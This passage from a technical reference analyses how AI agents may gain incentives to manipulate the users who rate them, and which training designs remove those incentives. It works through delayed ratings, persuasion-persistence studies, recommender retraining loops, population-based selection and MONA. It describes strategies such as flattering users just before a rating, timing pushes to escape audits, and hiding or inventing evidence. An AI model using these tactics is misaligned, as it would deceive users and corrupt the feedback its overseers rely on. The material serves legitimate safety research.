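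A path-specific objective counts only the causal paths from action to reward that avoid the delicate state, Z. To score an action a, the designer calculates the return with the robust state responding to a as usual, but with Z taking the values it would have had under some default action, ā. The agent maximises this hypothetical return. Since no path now leads from the action through Z to the reward, the agent has no instrumental control incentive on Z.

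For example, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1. A short path gives 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent would have to push them into the river to get past. An ordinary agent pushes them. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its reward as though the person stayed on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, however, it takes the short path, because it still adapts to changes in the delicate state (here, the person's position) that it did not plan.

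In Bob's case, the agent would stop planning to make him a believer, but it might respond to his beliefs if they changed for other reasons. The default also restarts from the present state at each decision, so once Bob has drifted, for whatever reason, the next comparison starts from his drifted state.

#### Side effects and stability

Removing the incentive protects people only if the agent does no harm by accident. Farquhar and colleagues call this assumption "stability". They compare a stable but manipulable system to a puzzle box that opens when pressed in the right places but withstands any amount of random handling. Whether a person's opinions resist accidental change in this way is an empirical question. One counterexample is enough to show that a system is unstable, but how to prove stability remains an open problem.

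Their own recommender simulation fails the test. It has ten types of users, who become more interested in any topic they see. The researchers treat preferences as delicate, but not users' loyalty to the service, since they consider it fair to win loyalty with good recommendations. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in preferences with little loss of accuracy. They did not stop it, because an accurate recommender repeatedly shows people the same topics, which changes their tastes. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

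That last result is also a problem for natural-shift reward, because a random recommender that changes people does not show how they would have developed on their own.

#### Estimating a mind that never existed

Farquhar and colleagues offer three ways to estimate the delicate state under the default. A designer can simulate a trusted policy to see how people would develop under it, use a rule of thumb for how people usually change, or hold the state fixed at its present value. Holding it fixed works when the state would have changed little anyway. They class current-reward-function optimization as an example of this third approach.

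None of these can be fully checked against reality. Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments cannot identify the quantity the agent maximises, except for effects that take a single step. For a human user, the calculation requires someone who experiences the results of one action but has the mind that a different action would have given them. An experiment can put a user in either condition, but it can't combine the two. The designer of a simulation can combine them, having written the rules for how each part changes.

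Late judgements add another difficulty. Waiting a month lets the user learn how the advice turned out, but their hypothetical self, who never received the advice, has learned nothing about it. A designer could treat knowledge of the outcome as part of the robust state, so that the hypothetical self receives it. The agent would then have a reason to control what users believe about the outcome, for instance by telling them that things are going well. Treating this knowledge as delicate would remove that incentive, but also the benefit of waiting. The designer would have to separate what the agent tells users from what they learn elsewhere, which is difficult when the agent is their main source of news.

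### Ruling out influence, or requiring agreement

Another approach keeps the present evaluator but limits which policies the agent may choose. Carroll and colleagues' constrained real-time reward, which supplied V_none in the definition of Δ, allows only policies that preserve the evaluator's natural evolution.

With this constraint, the agent can no longer exploit the time of judgement. A designer could wait a month for Bob's verdict and still know that Bob is the same as he would have been without the agent. Bob could learn from events during that month, as long as he would have learned the same things without the agent.

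The constraint also forbids nearly everything else an assistant might do. It rules out teaching someone algebra, because that changes how they judge later explanations, and cheering them up, because that changes their mood. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, inaction is the only policy it allows.

Their other proposal permits influence if every possible version of the evaluator agrees. For each evaluator state θ that the agent could bring about, the policy's total reward must be at least as high as the total for inaction:

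EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ.

EU_θ(π) is the expected total reward of policy π with R_θ applied to the whole episode. Among the policies that pass, the agent picks one where any other passing policy that raises EU_θ for some θ lowers it for another. Carroll and colleagues call this objective ParetoUD, where UD stands for "unambiguous desirability".

The requirement is strict. Natural Bob's total falls by 110 each time the agent influences him, so he vetoes any policy that influences him even once. Diana's tired self vetoes the personal trainer in the same way. The generous marker case is also safe, because both of that person's selves prefer inaction. Scores from different selves are never added together, so one self's high scores can't outweigh another's objection.

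The rule does allow influence in the case of Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. A future Taylor who cooks and one who teaches would each prefer their own career, but both agree with present Taylor that staying undecided would be worst. The agent may therefore push Taylor towards either career, and its choice determines which future Taylor will exist.

If every reachable self must agree, it doesn't matter when the evaluation happens, because all their judgments count whenever it does. But the agent can't learn what all these selves want by waiting for one person's rating. Someone would have to estimate how each would judge, perhaps from other people already in a similar condition. The rule also gives a veto to selves that only manipulation could produce. If an agent could turn a user into a fanatic who opposed all exercise, the fanatic's objection would block a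 nudge to take a walk, even if the agent never intended to create the fanatic.

Carroll and colleagues say that ParetoUD guarantees no harm to any self, but their own example of Charlie's water drinking suggests otherwise. Their table lists frightening him into aiming for three units as an optimal policy under ParetoUD. Calm Charlie prefers two units to one, and so does anxious Charlie, because drinking only one would leave him even further from his target. All of Charlie's possible selves agree, yet he ends up rating his day at −5 when he used to rate it at −1.

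The selves can agree because each compares amounts of water while taking its own level of anxiety as given. None of them judges whether Charlie should become anxious. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions in their model cannot directly express a preference about moving from one evaluator state to another, and they suggest adding such preferences. Charlie could then object to being frightened, but the designers would still have to decide whether to ask him before or after the fright.

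## How influence builds up and fades before a delayed rating

If the designers wait a month before asking Charlie about his fright, it may have worn off by then. But an agent that talks to him every day of that month can keep renewing it. Bob's case can't show which effect is stronger, because he changes completely in one step and changes back completely in the next. Most people change and change back gradually, so a better model needs influence that builds up and fades over time.

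The model below is an illustration, and all figures in this section without a named source are this reference's own arithmetic.

### A model of small pushes

Suppose an assistant gives a user some advice on day 0, and the company asks for a rating of that advice d days later. Before the rating, the assistant has n follow-up conversations with the user, the earliest of them on day 0 itself. In each one it can push the user towards a higher rating, for example by flattering them or talking up the advice. The advice itself contains no push. The model makes three assumptions:

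- a push of size a would raise the rating by a points if the user gave it at once;
- a fraction ρ of that rise survives each day, so a push that is g days old adds ρ^g × a to the rating;
- a push of size a costs the agent κa²/2 in reward, perhaps because it irritates the user or takes time the assistant could have spent helping.

The constant κ sets how expensive pushing is, and the square means that a push twice as large costs four times as much.

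Suppose half of the agent's influence survives each day (ρ = 0.5) and the rating comes on day 4. A single push of size 1 on day 0 leaves 0.5⁴ = 0.0625 by then. Making the same push every day from day 0 to day 3 leaves 0.0625 + 0.125 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.9375. With the same four-day delay, repeated pushes therefore leave fifteen times as much influence at the time of the rating as the single push.

More than half of that 0.9375 comes from the last push, so an agent that pushes equally hard every day wastes effort on the early ones. To find the best sizes, let w be the weight that the rating gives to the shift in the user. The agent's net gain is

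w Σ ρ^g a_g − (κ/2) Σ a_g²,

where both sums run over all the pushes and a_g is the size of the push that is g days old at the rating. Making a push slightly larger adds wρ^g to the rating per unit of size and costs κa_g. The best size is where these are equal:

a_g = wρ^g/κ.

With w and κ both equal to 1, the best four pushes are 0.0625, 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5. The agent starts gently and pushes hardest on the last day. Putting these sizes back into the net gain gives the value of influence:

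V = (w²/2κ) Σ ρ^(2g).

The exponent is 2g because fading reduces V in two ways. An earlier push has less effect on the rating, and the agent therefore makes it smaller. The sum is 0.0039 for the single push on day 0 and 0.332 for the four daily pushes, so V is 85 times as large with four conversations as with one.

V is the model's version of Δ, the reward the agent gains by influencing the evaluator instead of leaving them alone. V is positive whenever there is at least one conversation, because a tiny push has almost no downside for the agent. The agent therefore has an incentive to influence the evaluator at every delay, though the size of that incentive varies.

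That would change if each push also carried a fixed penalty of 0.01 to represent, say, a small risk that the company notices. With w = κ = 1, a push is worth 0.125 the day before the rating, 0.031 two days before and 0.008 three days before. The agent would then not push at all until two days before the rating, so an audit of its earlier conversations would find no pushes.

### Silence before the rating

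The next table gives the sum Σ ρ^(2g), to which V is proportional, for different patterns of contact.

| Follow-up conversations | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 1 (no fading) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, four days before the rating | 0.0039 | 0.43 | 1 |
| Daily for the last four days | 0.332 | 2.43 | 4 |
| Daily for the last 30 days | 0.333 | 4.26 | 30 |
| Daily for 30 days, then a further seven days of silence | 0.00002 | 0.97 | 30 |

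When influence fades quickly, extra conversations add very little. The sum can't exceed ρ²/(1 − ρ²). With ρ = 0.5, that limit is 1/3, and the conversation on the day before the rating contributes 0.25 by itself. Moving the rating from day 4 to day 30 while the daily conversations continue therefore raises V by less than half a percent.

Silence has a much larger effect. Each extra day without contact makes every push a day older, which multiplies V by ρ². With ρ = 0.5, each silent day divides V by four, so two days cut it by more than 90%. With ρ = 0.9, the same cut takes eleven days.

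If influence doesn't fade, periods of silence don't reduce V, which grows in proportion to the number of conversations, n. The agent then has thirty times as much to gain from a month of daily conversations as from a single one.

A company that wants a late rating could thus reduce the incentive by withholding the assistant from the user for a while before asking. Few users would accept losing their assistant for a week. The company could instead ask only users who happen to have stayed away, but these may be the people who like the assistant least. It could also have a different model, one that gets no reward from the rating, handle the conversations before it. The necessary length of the gap depends on ρ, and some measurements of ρ now exist.

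### How long AI persuasion lasts

The best evidence is about political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had AI models argue for a political position with British adults, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed 36% of the immediate effect in one set of conversations and 42% in another.

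If the effect faded at a steady rate, about 97% of it survived each day. V depends on the square of the surviving share, so a month without further conversation before the rating would cut V to between 13% and 18% of its value for a rating given straight after the conversation.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested a longer delay in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants discussed British policy questions with either an AI or a human persuader, and some of the human persuaders were world-class debaters. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations (median ten), 2,782 of the participants rated their opinions again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, or 14% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero.

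The 14% figure is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the remaining effect runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, or roughly 3% to 26% of the original, and the researchers had not registered the follow-up in advance. Even so, the estimate doesn't fit a constant rate of fading, because less than 0.02% of the influence would remain after ten months at the rate measured in 2025. The two experiments used different models, so the results can't establish the shape of the curve, but they suggest that influence fades fast at first and then slowly.

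A lasting remainder would matter for an agent that has many conversations, because the sum would no longer have a limit. If 14% of every push is permanent, each old conversation adds about 0.14², or 0.02, to the sum. About fifty old conversations would be worth as much to the agent as one on the day of the rating. Silence wouldn't remove this part of the incentive.

This calculation assumes that repeated pushes add up, which nobody has established. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect. People's opinions may have little room left to move after the first few pushes, or people may stop listening to an argument they have heard before. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset in which people discussed one topic with the same AI model across four weeks, could help answer this question because it records how opinions changed over that time, not just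 where they ended up.

Some shorter experiments found no fading. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then argued for leniency about acts they had judged harshly and for strictness about acts they had judged mildly. The average rating of the harshly judged acts fell from 7.48 to 6.98, and was 6.81 two weeks later.

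Over the two weeks, the effect of arguing for leniency neither grew nor faded relative to discussing an act in neutral terms. Ratings of both sets of acts fell by 0.17 points, although Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing stronger. The sample was small, with 47 people at the follow-up. The direction of the argument also depended on the initial rating, and extreme ratings tend to become more moderate the second time people give them. This could explain the effect, but the researchers report that further analyses ruled it out.

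*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) describes a larger experiment, with 400 participants. It found that an AI-led conversation made people more willing to admit that they might be wrong, and that the effect was the same size 14 days later. But the confidence interval includes a loss of nearly half. An effect that faded by 3% a day, as in the 2025 political experiment, would lose only about a third in 14 days, so the result is compatible with that rate.

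In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), people who talked to a model programmed to favour moral rules shifted their moral views, but part of that shift faded within two weeks. The shift did not fade significantly among people whose model favoured the best overall consequences. Each group had only about 60 people.

Other effects were small or undetectable at follow-up. In the fundraising experiment of Hackenburg and colleagues, an AI persuaded people to give far more of a £1 bonus to charity than professional fundraisers did. When the same people received a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI's earlier appeal nor the fundraisers' detectably affected how much they gave. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reported that the effect of spoken AI conversations on people's party preferences was 0.8% after one week.

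No single value of ρ fits all of these results. For political opinions, a week of silence would be far too short, since with 97% retention a day it would reduce V by only about a third. A month would reduce it by more than 80%. These experiments measured opinions on a topic rather than ratings of the AI, so a user's fondness for an assistant may fade faster or more slowly than a view on housing policy.

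### Evidence that the agent does not control

When the rating comes late, the user may also know how the advice turned out. The more they know about that, the less their rating depends on the impression the assistant made.

To add this to the model, suppose that the user learns one relevant fact each day and also talks to the assistant each day, so that n counts both. The user's impression has a weight of 1 and each fact has a weight of q. If the rating is the weighted average, the share that comes from the impression is

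w = 1/(1 + qn).

With q = 0.1, ten facts count for as much as the impression does. If influence doesn't fade, the sum in V is simply n, and

V = (1/2κ) × n/(1 + qn)².

Each extra day gives the agent one more push but reduces the weight of all its pushes. The extra push matters more until n = 1/q, when the facts begin to outweigh the impression. After that, the loss of weight matters more and V falls. The table's last column gives n/(1 + qn)² for q = 0.1, and the other columns give the equivalent figures with fading.

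| Days of conversation and evidence (n) | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.97 | ρ = 1 (no fading) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 1.27 | 1.39 |
| 7 | 0.12 | 1.91 | 2.42 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 1.82 | 2.50 |
| 40 | 0.01 | 0.58 | 1.60 |

Without fading, the incentive is strongest at a delay of ten days. If influence fades at the rate measured for political opinions, the incentive peaks at seven days, and with ρ = 0.5 it peaks at two. These peaks depend on q, which I expect to differ from one kind of advice to another, since a restaurant recommendation proves right or wrong in an evening and a pension plan may take decades.

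A designer who compared only a very short delay with a very long one could miss the peak in the incentive. If influence doesn't fade, the incentive is 0.83 at both n = 1 and n = 100, but rises to three times that in between.

A period without contact now helps even if influence never fades, because the user keeps learning facts while the assistant adds no further influence. Suppose the assistant talks to the user for ten days and then has no contact for thirty. The figure is 10/(1 + 4)² = 0.4, compared with 2.5 if the user gives the rating straight after the ten days and 1.6 if the conversations continue for all forty.

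The evidence also gives the agent more incentive to offer advice that works. After forty days, 80% of the rating depends on how things turned out, a larger share than on the first day.

The model probably counts some evidence twice. People in the persuasion experiments kept reading the news and arguing with friends, so part of the fading measured there may come from opposing arguments rather than forgetting. A designer who used ρ = 0.97 with a separate value for q would then overestimate how much protection a delay gives.

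### When the agent controls the evidence or the date

An assistant that reads the user's email or summarises their news can leave out some of the facts that we have so far assumed always reach the user. If it hides nine facts in ten, q falls from 0.1 to 0.01. Without fading, the figure for one day then rises only from 0.83 to 0.98, but the figure for forty days rises from 1.6 to 20.4, and the peak moves from ten days to a hundred.

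The reward for hiding evidence is therefore small when the rating comes early and grows with the delay. A company that lengthens the delay so users can learn from experience also gives the assistant more reason to control what they learn.

The assistant could invent favourable facts as well as hide unfavourable ones, and users may not notice. In the debates run by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones. The claims were about public policy, and participants had little chance to check them during a 14-minute conversation. Users can more easily check some claims about their own lives, such as whether a colleague they quarrelled with says good morning.

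An agent that chooses when to ask for the rating can avoid the silent interval. With ρ = 0.5, daily conversations that end the day before the rating bring the sum to at most 1/3. If the agent asks immediately after a push, that push hasn't faded, and the limit rises to 4/3. If influence doesn't fade but evidence accumulates, the agent does best by asking when n reaches 1/q, just before the evidence outweighs the impression.

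If the designers fix the date instead, an agent that knows the date can save its strongest push for the day before. A surprise rating prevents this. Suppose that each day there is a 1-in-30 chance that the rating form arrives the next day, the agent gets no warning, and no evidence arrives. The agent then has to push a little every day, and most of its pushes fade before the rating. The table compares this case with a rating that the agent knows will come on day 30.

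| Daily survival of influence | Known date | Surprise date |
|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| ρ = 0.97 | 13.4 | 8.1 |
| ρ = 1 | 30 | 30 |

Hiding the rating date from the agent cuts its incentive to influence the evaluator by about 90% if influence halves every day, but only by about 40% if influence fades at the rate measured for political opinions. If influence never fades, hiding the date makes no difference, because the agent loses nothing by acting early.

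### Updating only at the end of an epoch

Economists and computer scientists have studied a related problem, in which people manipulate a system that learns from them. Dai, Golrezaei and Jaillet (2025), in *Efficiency, Feasibility, and Incentive-Awareness in Constrained Online Resource Allocation*, consider a planner that repeatedly assigns a scarce resource, such as time on a shared computer, to one of several claimants. Each claimant reports how much the resource is worth to them. The planner also sets internal prices for using its budget and adjusts them as it learns about demand. A claimant can therefore gain by misreporting now to get a better price later.

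Their remedy combines three measures:

- The winner pays an amount that makes honesty the best policy for anyone who cares only about the current round.
- The planner keeps its internal prices fixed for a whole block of rounds, called an epoch, and updates them only when the epoch ends.
- In a few randomly chosen rounds, the planner offers a random claimant the resource at a random price, so a claimant who has exaggerated may have to overpay and one who has understated may miss a bargain.

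A misreport can then affect prices only after the epoch ends. If r rounds remain and the claimant discounts later rewards by γ per round, the future gain is at most γ^r/(1 − γ). The random offers cause an immediate expected loss of at least m²/(2KL), where m is the size of the misreport, K the number of claimants and L the length of the epoch. The gain shrinks exponentially with r while the loss stays the same, so a large misreport can benefit the claimant only near the end of an epoch. Dai and colleagues prove that there is an equilibrium in which the number of large misreports per epoch grows only with the logarithm of the epoch's length.

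This protection depends heavily on how impatient the claimant is. One example has ten claimants, epochs of 1,000 rounds and a misreport of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. With γ = 0.9, a claimant would lose more by misreporting than it could gain whenever at least 160 rounds remain, so it has no reason to misreport in the first 840 rounds. With γ = 0.99, about 1,900 rounds would have to remain, which is longer than the epoch, so the bound does not rule out misreporting in any round.

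Wu, Zhong and Yang (2025), in *Learning to Lead*, prove a similar result for a single strategic participant whose rewards never exceed B in size. If the learning system ignores what it observes in a round for the next ℓ rounds, the participant will give up at most 2Bγ^ℓ/(1 − γ) in that round to manipulate it. With γ = 0.9 and ℓ = 100, this bound is about 0.0005B. With γ = 0.99 and the same delay, the bound is about 73B, which has no effect because a participant can't lose more than 2B in one round.

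In both papers, people or firms manipulate an algorithm, whereas here an AI agent manipulates the person who evaluates it. A planner can keep its prices fixed for 1,000 rounds, so misreports have no effect during that epoch. But a company can't keep its users' opinions fixed for a month, so flattery starts to affect them at once.

The protection also has a different source. In the model of pushes, silence helps because influence on a person fades, whereas the planner's data don't fade and waiting helps only because the claimants care less about later rewards. An AI agent need not be impatient, since its designers set its discount factor, γ. Evans and Kasirzadeh, for example, set theirs at 0.999.

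The closest equivalent in AI training would be to fix the standard of judgement instead of postponing the judgement. A company could write down what its users currently consider good advice, score the assistant against that text for three months, and then consult them to revise it. Changing a user's opinion would not raise the assistant's score until the revision. An assistant that discounts future reward heavily enough would then have little reason to influence users, except in the last days before the consultation.

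Fixed standards go out of date, and Dai and colleagues calculate how much their planner loses as a result. If the planner updates rarely and has no further help, its shortfall from the ideal allocation grows at least as fast as T^(2/3) over T rounds, compared with √T for a planner that faces honest claimants. Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000 over a million rounds. They eliminate nearly all of this difference by having the planner predict demand for the coming epoch before it sets prices. A company could likewise try to predict how its users' standards will change over the next three months, but it would have to exclude any change the assistant itself had caused.

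## Short-horizon training and how long horizons return

Designers set an AI agent's discount factor, so they can also make the agent ignore all future rewards. Suppose flattering a user lowers an assistant's rating today by half a point and raises tomorrow's by a full point. An agent that counts both days gains half a point by flattering. An agent with a horizon of H = 1, or equivalently a discount factor of γ = 0, counts only today's rating and would lose half a point.

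Training for one step at a time therefore removes the incentive for influence that pays only later. Designers don't have to recognise the influence or guess what form it might take. Influence that pays at once, such as clickbait, remains profitable, and the protection against slower kinds depends on three conditions:

- the evaluator judges each action before it has had time to change them;
- the reward for a step doesn't include anything that happens in later steps;
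- no other part of the development process favours agents that earn more later.

In Bob's case, the first condition fails when the designers ask for his verdict one step late. The other two conditions can fail unnoticed because the declared horizon is still one step. A system's effective horizon is how far ahead the whole process, including retraining and the choice between versions, selects for reward. It can be much longer than H. This definition is broader than Liotet's 1/(1 − γ), which depends only on the declared objective. Worked figures in this section without a named source are this reference's own arithmetic.

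### How a greedy recommender learns to plan

Carroll and colleagues explain how the second condition fails in a common kind of recommender. For each item it could show, the system predicts a long-term result, such as how long the user will keep watching in this session or whether they will come back, and it shows the item with the best prediction. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube used session watch time this way in 2016. The system looks myopic because it picks one item at a time and never compares sequences. But the company records what users do next, retrains the predictor on those records and deploys the new version.

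This loop amounts to policy iteration, a standard reinforcement learning method that alternates between two steps. The first, policy evaluation, estimates the total reward that follows each action if the agent then continues with its current policy. Here, that step is retraining the predictor. The second, policy improvement, switches to the action with the highest estimate in each state, which here means showing the item with the best prediction. If the estimates are accurate enough, the loop converges to the policy that maximises the long-term metric, as if the company had trained the recommender over the full horizon from the start.

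This can happen in a session of just two videos. An unconvinced user watches 10 minutes of a news video or 4 minutes of a conspiracy video. One conspiracy video convinces them, and they then watch 20 minutes of a conspiracy video but only 2 minutes of a news video. The company starts by always showing news, except for a few random recommendations that let the predictor learn about the alternatives. The last two columns give the predicted minutes watched from the current video to the end of the session.

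| Slot and user | Video | Minutes for this video alone | First predictor | Second predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First slot, unconvinced | News | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| First slot, unconvinced | Conspiracy | 4 | 6 | 24 |
| Second slot, unconvinced | News | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Second slot, unconvinced | Conspiracy | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Second slot, convinced | News | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second slot, convinced | Conspiracy | 20 | 20 | 20 |

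The first predictor is trained on sessions in which news nearly always came second. Sessions that opened with a conspiracy video therefore lasted only 4 + 2 = 6 minutes, so the recommender still opens with news. But it now shows conspiracy content to the few users whom a random recommendation has convinced, so sessions that happen to open with a conspiracy video now last 4 + 20 = 24 minutes. After the next retraining, the recommender opens with one for everybody.

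The system never planned two videos ahead. If the company had trained it only on minutes watched for the current video, it would have kept showing news to unconvinced users however often it was retrained, because they watch news for 10 minutes and the alternative for 4. If the estimates are accurate, a session of H videos needs at most H rounds of retraining for every choice to be optimal, because each round makes the choice optimal in at least one more slot, counting back from the end.

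Carroll and colleagues attach several caveats to the argument, and the same example shows how much they can matter:

- Estimates may be poor. If the predictor mixes old sessions with new ones, it switches only once the new ones make up more than 78% of its data on sessions that open with a conspiracy video. Without any random recommendations, it would have no such sessions to learn from.
- Users change. If they grew sceptical and the first video convinced only half of them, opening with it would yield 19 minutes on average, one less than news. A predictor trained on last month's users would still expect 24.
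- Companies filter and re-rank recommendations. A rule against two consecutive videos on the same topic would cut the conspiracy session back to 6 minutes.

Carroll and colleagues say that nobody has yet studied how much such factors weaken the effect in practice. The equivalence also requires a metric that either has a fixed end, such as the close of the session, or is a discounted total. Watch time over the next seven days meets neither condition, because the seven-day window moves forward with every recommendation. Retraining on it still rewards influence that increases watch time within a week, but repeated retraining is not guaranteed to converge to the best long-run policy.

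The same argument applies to a chat assistant. If a company scored each reply by whether the user was still a customer a month later, training could treat each reply as a separate one-step problem. But the score would still depend on all the conversations in that month and on how the assistant behaved in them.

### Selection between learners

Even if each reward covers only one step, developers may choose between several trained agents by how well they perform later. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether this selection undoes myopia. Auto-induced distributional shift is their name for a change in an algorithm's inputs caused by its own outputs. For example, a news site's algorithm can predict clicks more accurately by learning about its readers, or it can cause such a shift by changing its readership until clicks become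 easier to predict.

An incentive is present if a behaviour would improve performance. It is hidden from a learner that would not pick up the behaviour more often than by chance, even with unlimited capacity and training, and revealed to a learner that would. A myopic recommender may therefore refrain from influencing users only because its training method hides an incentive that is still present, and an apparently harmless change of method could reveal it.

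Their main test is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by a full point, just like the flattery in the opening example. Constant cooperation earns 0 per step and constant defection earns −0.5, but a myopic agent should still defect, because defecting gives half a point more immediate reward at every step. Cooperation is therefore the unwanted behaviour in this test, and it represents giving up reward now to make a change that raises reward later.

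Krueger and colleagues trained agents on this game with γ = 0, and the agents almost always learned to defect. The researchers then added population-based training, a common method for tuning learning systems. It trains a group of learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. In large populations, agents now often learned to cooperate, even though each one still learned only from its immediate reward. Populations ranged from 10 to 1,000 agents, and cooperation was more common in larger populations and when selection happened more often.

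Selection used only the reward from the last step of each interval. A learner that had cooperated throughout still earned 0 on that step, while one that had always defected earned −0.5. A single step's reward includes the benefits of earlier actions if the agent has had time to change its circumstances.

This doesn't explain why some agents cooperated even when selection took place after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection can also favor cooperators through a correlation, because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated at the previous step, which raises its current reward. In their example, one of five cooperating learners suddenly defects. It earns 0.5, the highest reward, so selection replaces another learner with a copy of it. At the next step, the copy earns 0.5 and the original earns −0.5. Krueger and colleagues describe a repeating cycle, but under their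 rules the defectors die out. At the third step, both defectors earn −0.5, less than the cooperators' 0, and selection has replaced both by the end of the fifth.

To separate the two explanations, the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer loop that adjusted each agent to increase its total reward over an interval. These agents cooperated only if the interval was longer than one step, as one would expect if the longer timescale caused the cooperation.

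Krueger and colleagues found the same pattern in a prediction task with no actions. The system had to predict two random numbers that averaged zero, so the best prediction for both was zero. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other would stop varying at the next step and become easy to predict. The ordinary learner kept its predictions near zero, while selection between learners favoured the higher prediction. A prediction of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the expected squared error, so it lowers the total error if the other number's variance is greater than 0.25.

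### A myopic learner misled by its own habits

Correlation can also produce cooperation without selection between agents. Krueger and colleagues tested Q-learning with γ = 0, in which the agent keeps a running average of the reward for each move and chooses the move with the higher average, except on one step in ten, when it chooses at random. If the previous move were cooperation half the time and defection half the time, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But an agent that usually cooperates has mostly sampled cooperation right after another cooperation, when it earns 0 instead of −1.

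In 10 of 30 runs, the agent kept cooperating most of the time, with both averages close to −0.07. Plausibly, an occasional defection earns 0.5 and makes defecting look better, but the agent then defects several times in a row at −0.5 each, until cooperating looks better again. In the other runs, the agent settled on defecting. The cooperation persisted when the researchers extended some of the runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000.

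The result is fragile. It appeared only when the researchers started the agent in the cooperative state and gave it an artificial memory of a bad experience with defecting. Without this help, the agent always learned to defect. The agent also couldn't observe its own previous move. If it could, it would keep separate averages for moves that followed cooperation and moves that followed defection, and find that defecting was better in both cases. Similarly, an assistant that can't observe a user's mood may attribute high ratings to its friendly style when they are really due to the goodwill it has built up.

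### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. When the site puts an article in the top position, users of the type who saw it become more interested in its topic. They also become more loyal to the site, in proportion to how much the article interests them, and loyal types visit more often. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict clicks, and its training doesn't account for how it changes the users.

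The researchers ran 20 trials with a group of 20 recommenders, with and without selection for accuracy every ten steps. With selection, the recommenders became accurate sooner, the users changed faster, and their interests drifted further overall. After a few hundred steps, one type of user usually made up nearly the whole readership.

Users changed in both conditions because the researchers had built that into the simulation, so the evidence for a revealed incentive is the difference in how much they changed. A more accurate recommender might cause more change just by showing users articles they like, so Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders of equal accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders that had gone through selection changed users more than the others did, but at low accuracy they changed users less. This comparison can't fully separate cause from effect, because predictions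 also become more accurate when users become more alike. The result held only if the initial mix of users was fairly even and loyalty changed faster than interests.

### Swapping users between learners

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy. They run as many copies of the environment as there are learners and move every learner to a different copy after each step. If a learner cooperates, the benefit then goes to the next learner in that copy, which looks better in the next round of selection. The method requires more learners than there are steps between rounds of selection, so that no learner returns to a copy before selection.

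In the prediction and game tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without selection. With ten learners and selection after every step, however, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping also prevented persistent cooperation in every Q-learning run. In the news simulation, it had no clear effect on how fast or how far selection changed the users. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuitable there because the copies of the site diverge, and a recommender that suits one readership may not suit the next.

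Companies often choose between versions by hand. Suppose a company gives two versions of an assistant to separate groups of users for a month and keeps the version with the higher ratings in the last week. If one version flatters users every day, with the same effects on ratings as in the opening example, each day's flattery lowers that day's rating by half a point and raises the next day's by one point, so the flattering version wins by half a point. If the company instead assigned a version at random for each day's conversation, both versions would benefit equally from the previous day's flattery, and the flattering version would lose by half a point.

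Random assignment by conversation, a simple form of context swapping, removes the reward for long-term usefulness along with the reward for long-term influence. If one version gave better advice and users came to trust the assistant as a result, both versions would share the credit.

### Foresight without rewarding results

An agent that ignores the future is of little use for tasks whose early steps pay off only later, such as planning a piece of software. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to keep the foresight while training for one step. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Instead of the sum of present and later rewards, a MONA agent maximises

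r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a),

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the evaluator's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The evaluator makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can therefore learn a plan of many steps, but only if each step looks sensible to the evaluator at the time.

This is close to the opposite of asking for a rating a month later, once the user has seen the consequences. MONA excludes the consequences because they can reward plans that the evaluator would never have approved. The delay d can still be large if the evaluator sees no results of the action and has no contact with the agent while deliberating. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that an evaluator could base an approval on a prediction market or even a whole research project, as long as it doesn't use the actual outcome.

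MONA is meant to prevent what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high total reward from an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to work. They prove that, when choosing an action, an ordinary agent can have an instrumental control incentive on every later state and reward. A MONA agent can have one only on the state and rewards of the current step, so the incentive does not extend to flattering an evaluator today to get a kinder judgement tomorrow.

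### Three tests of MONA

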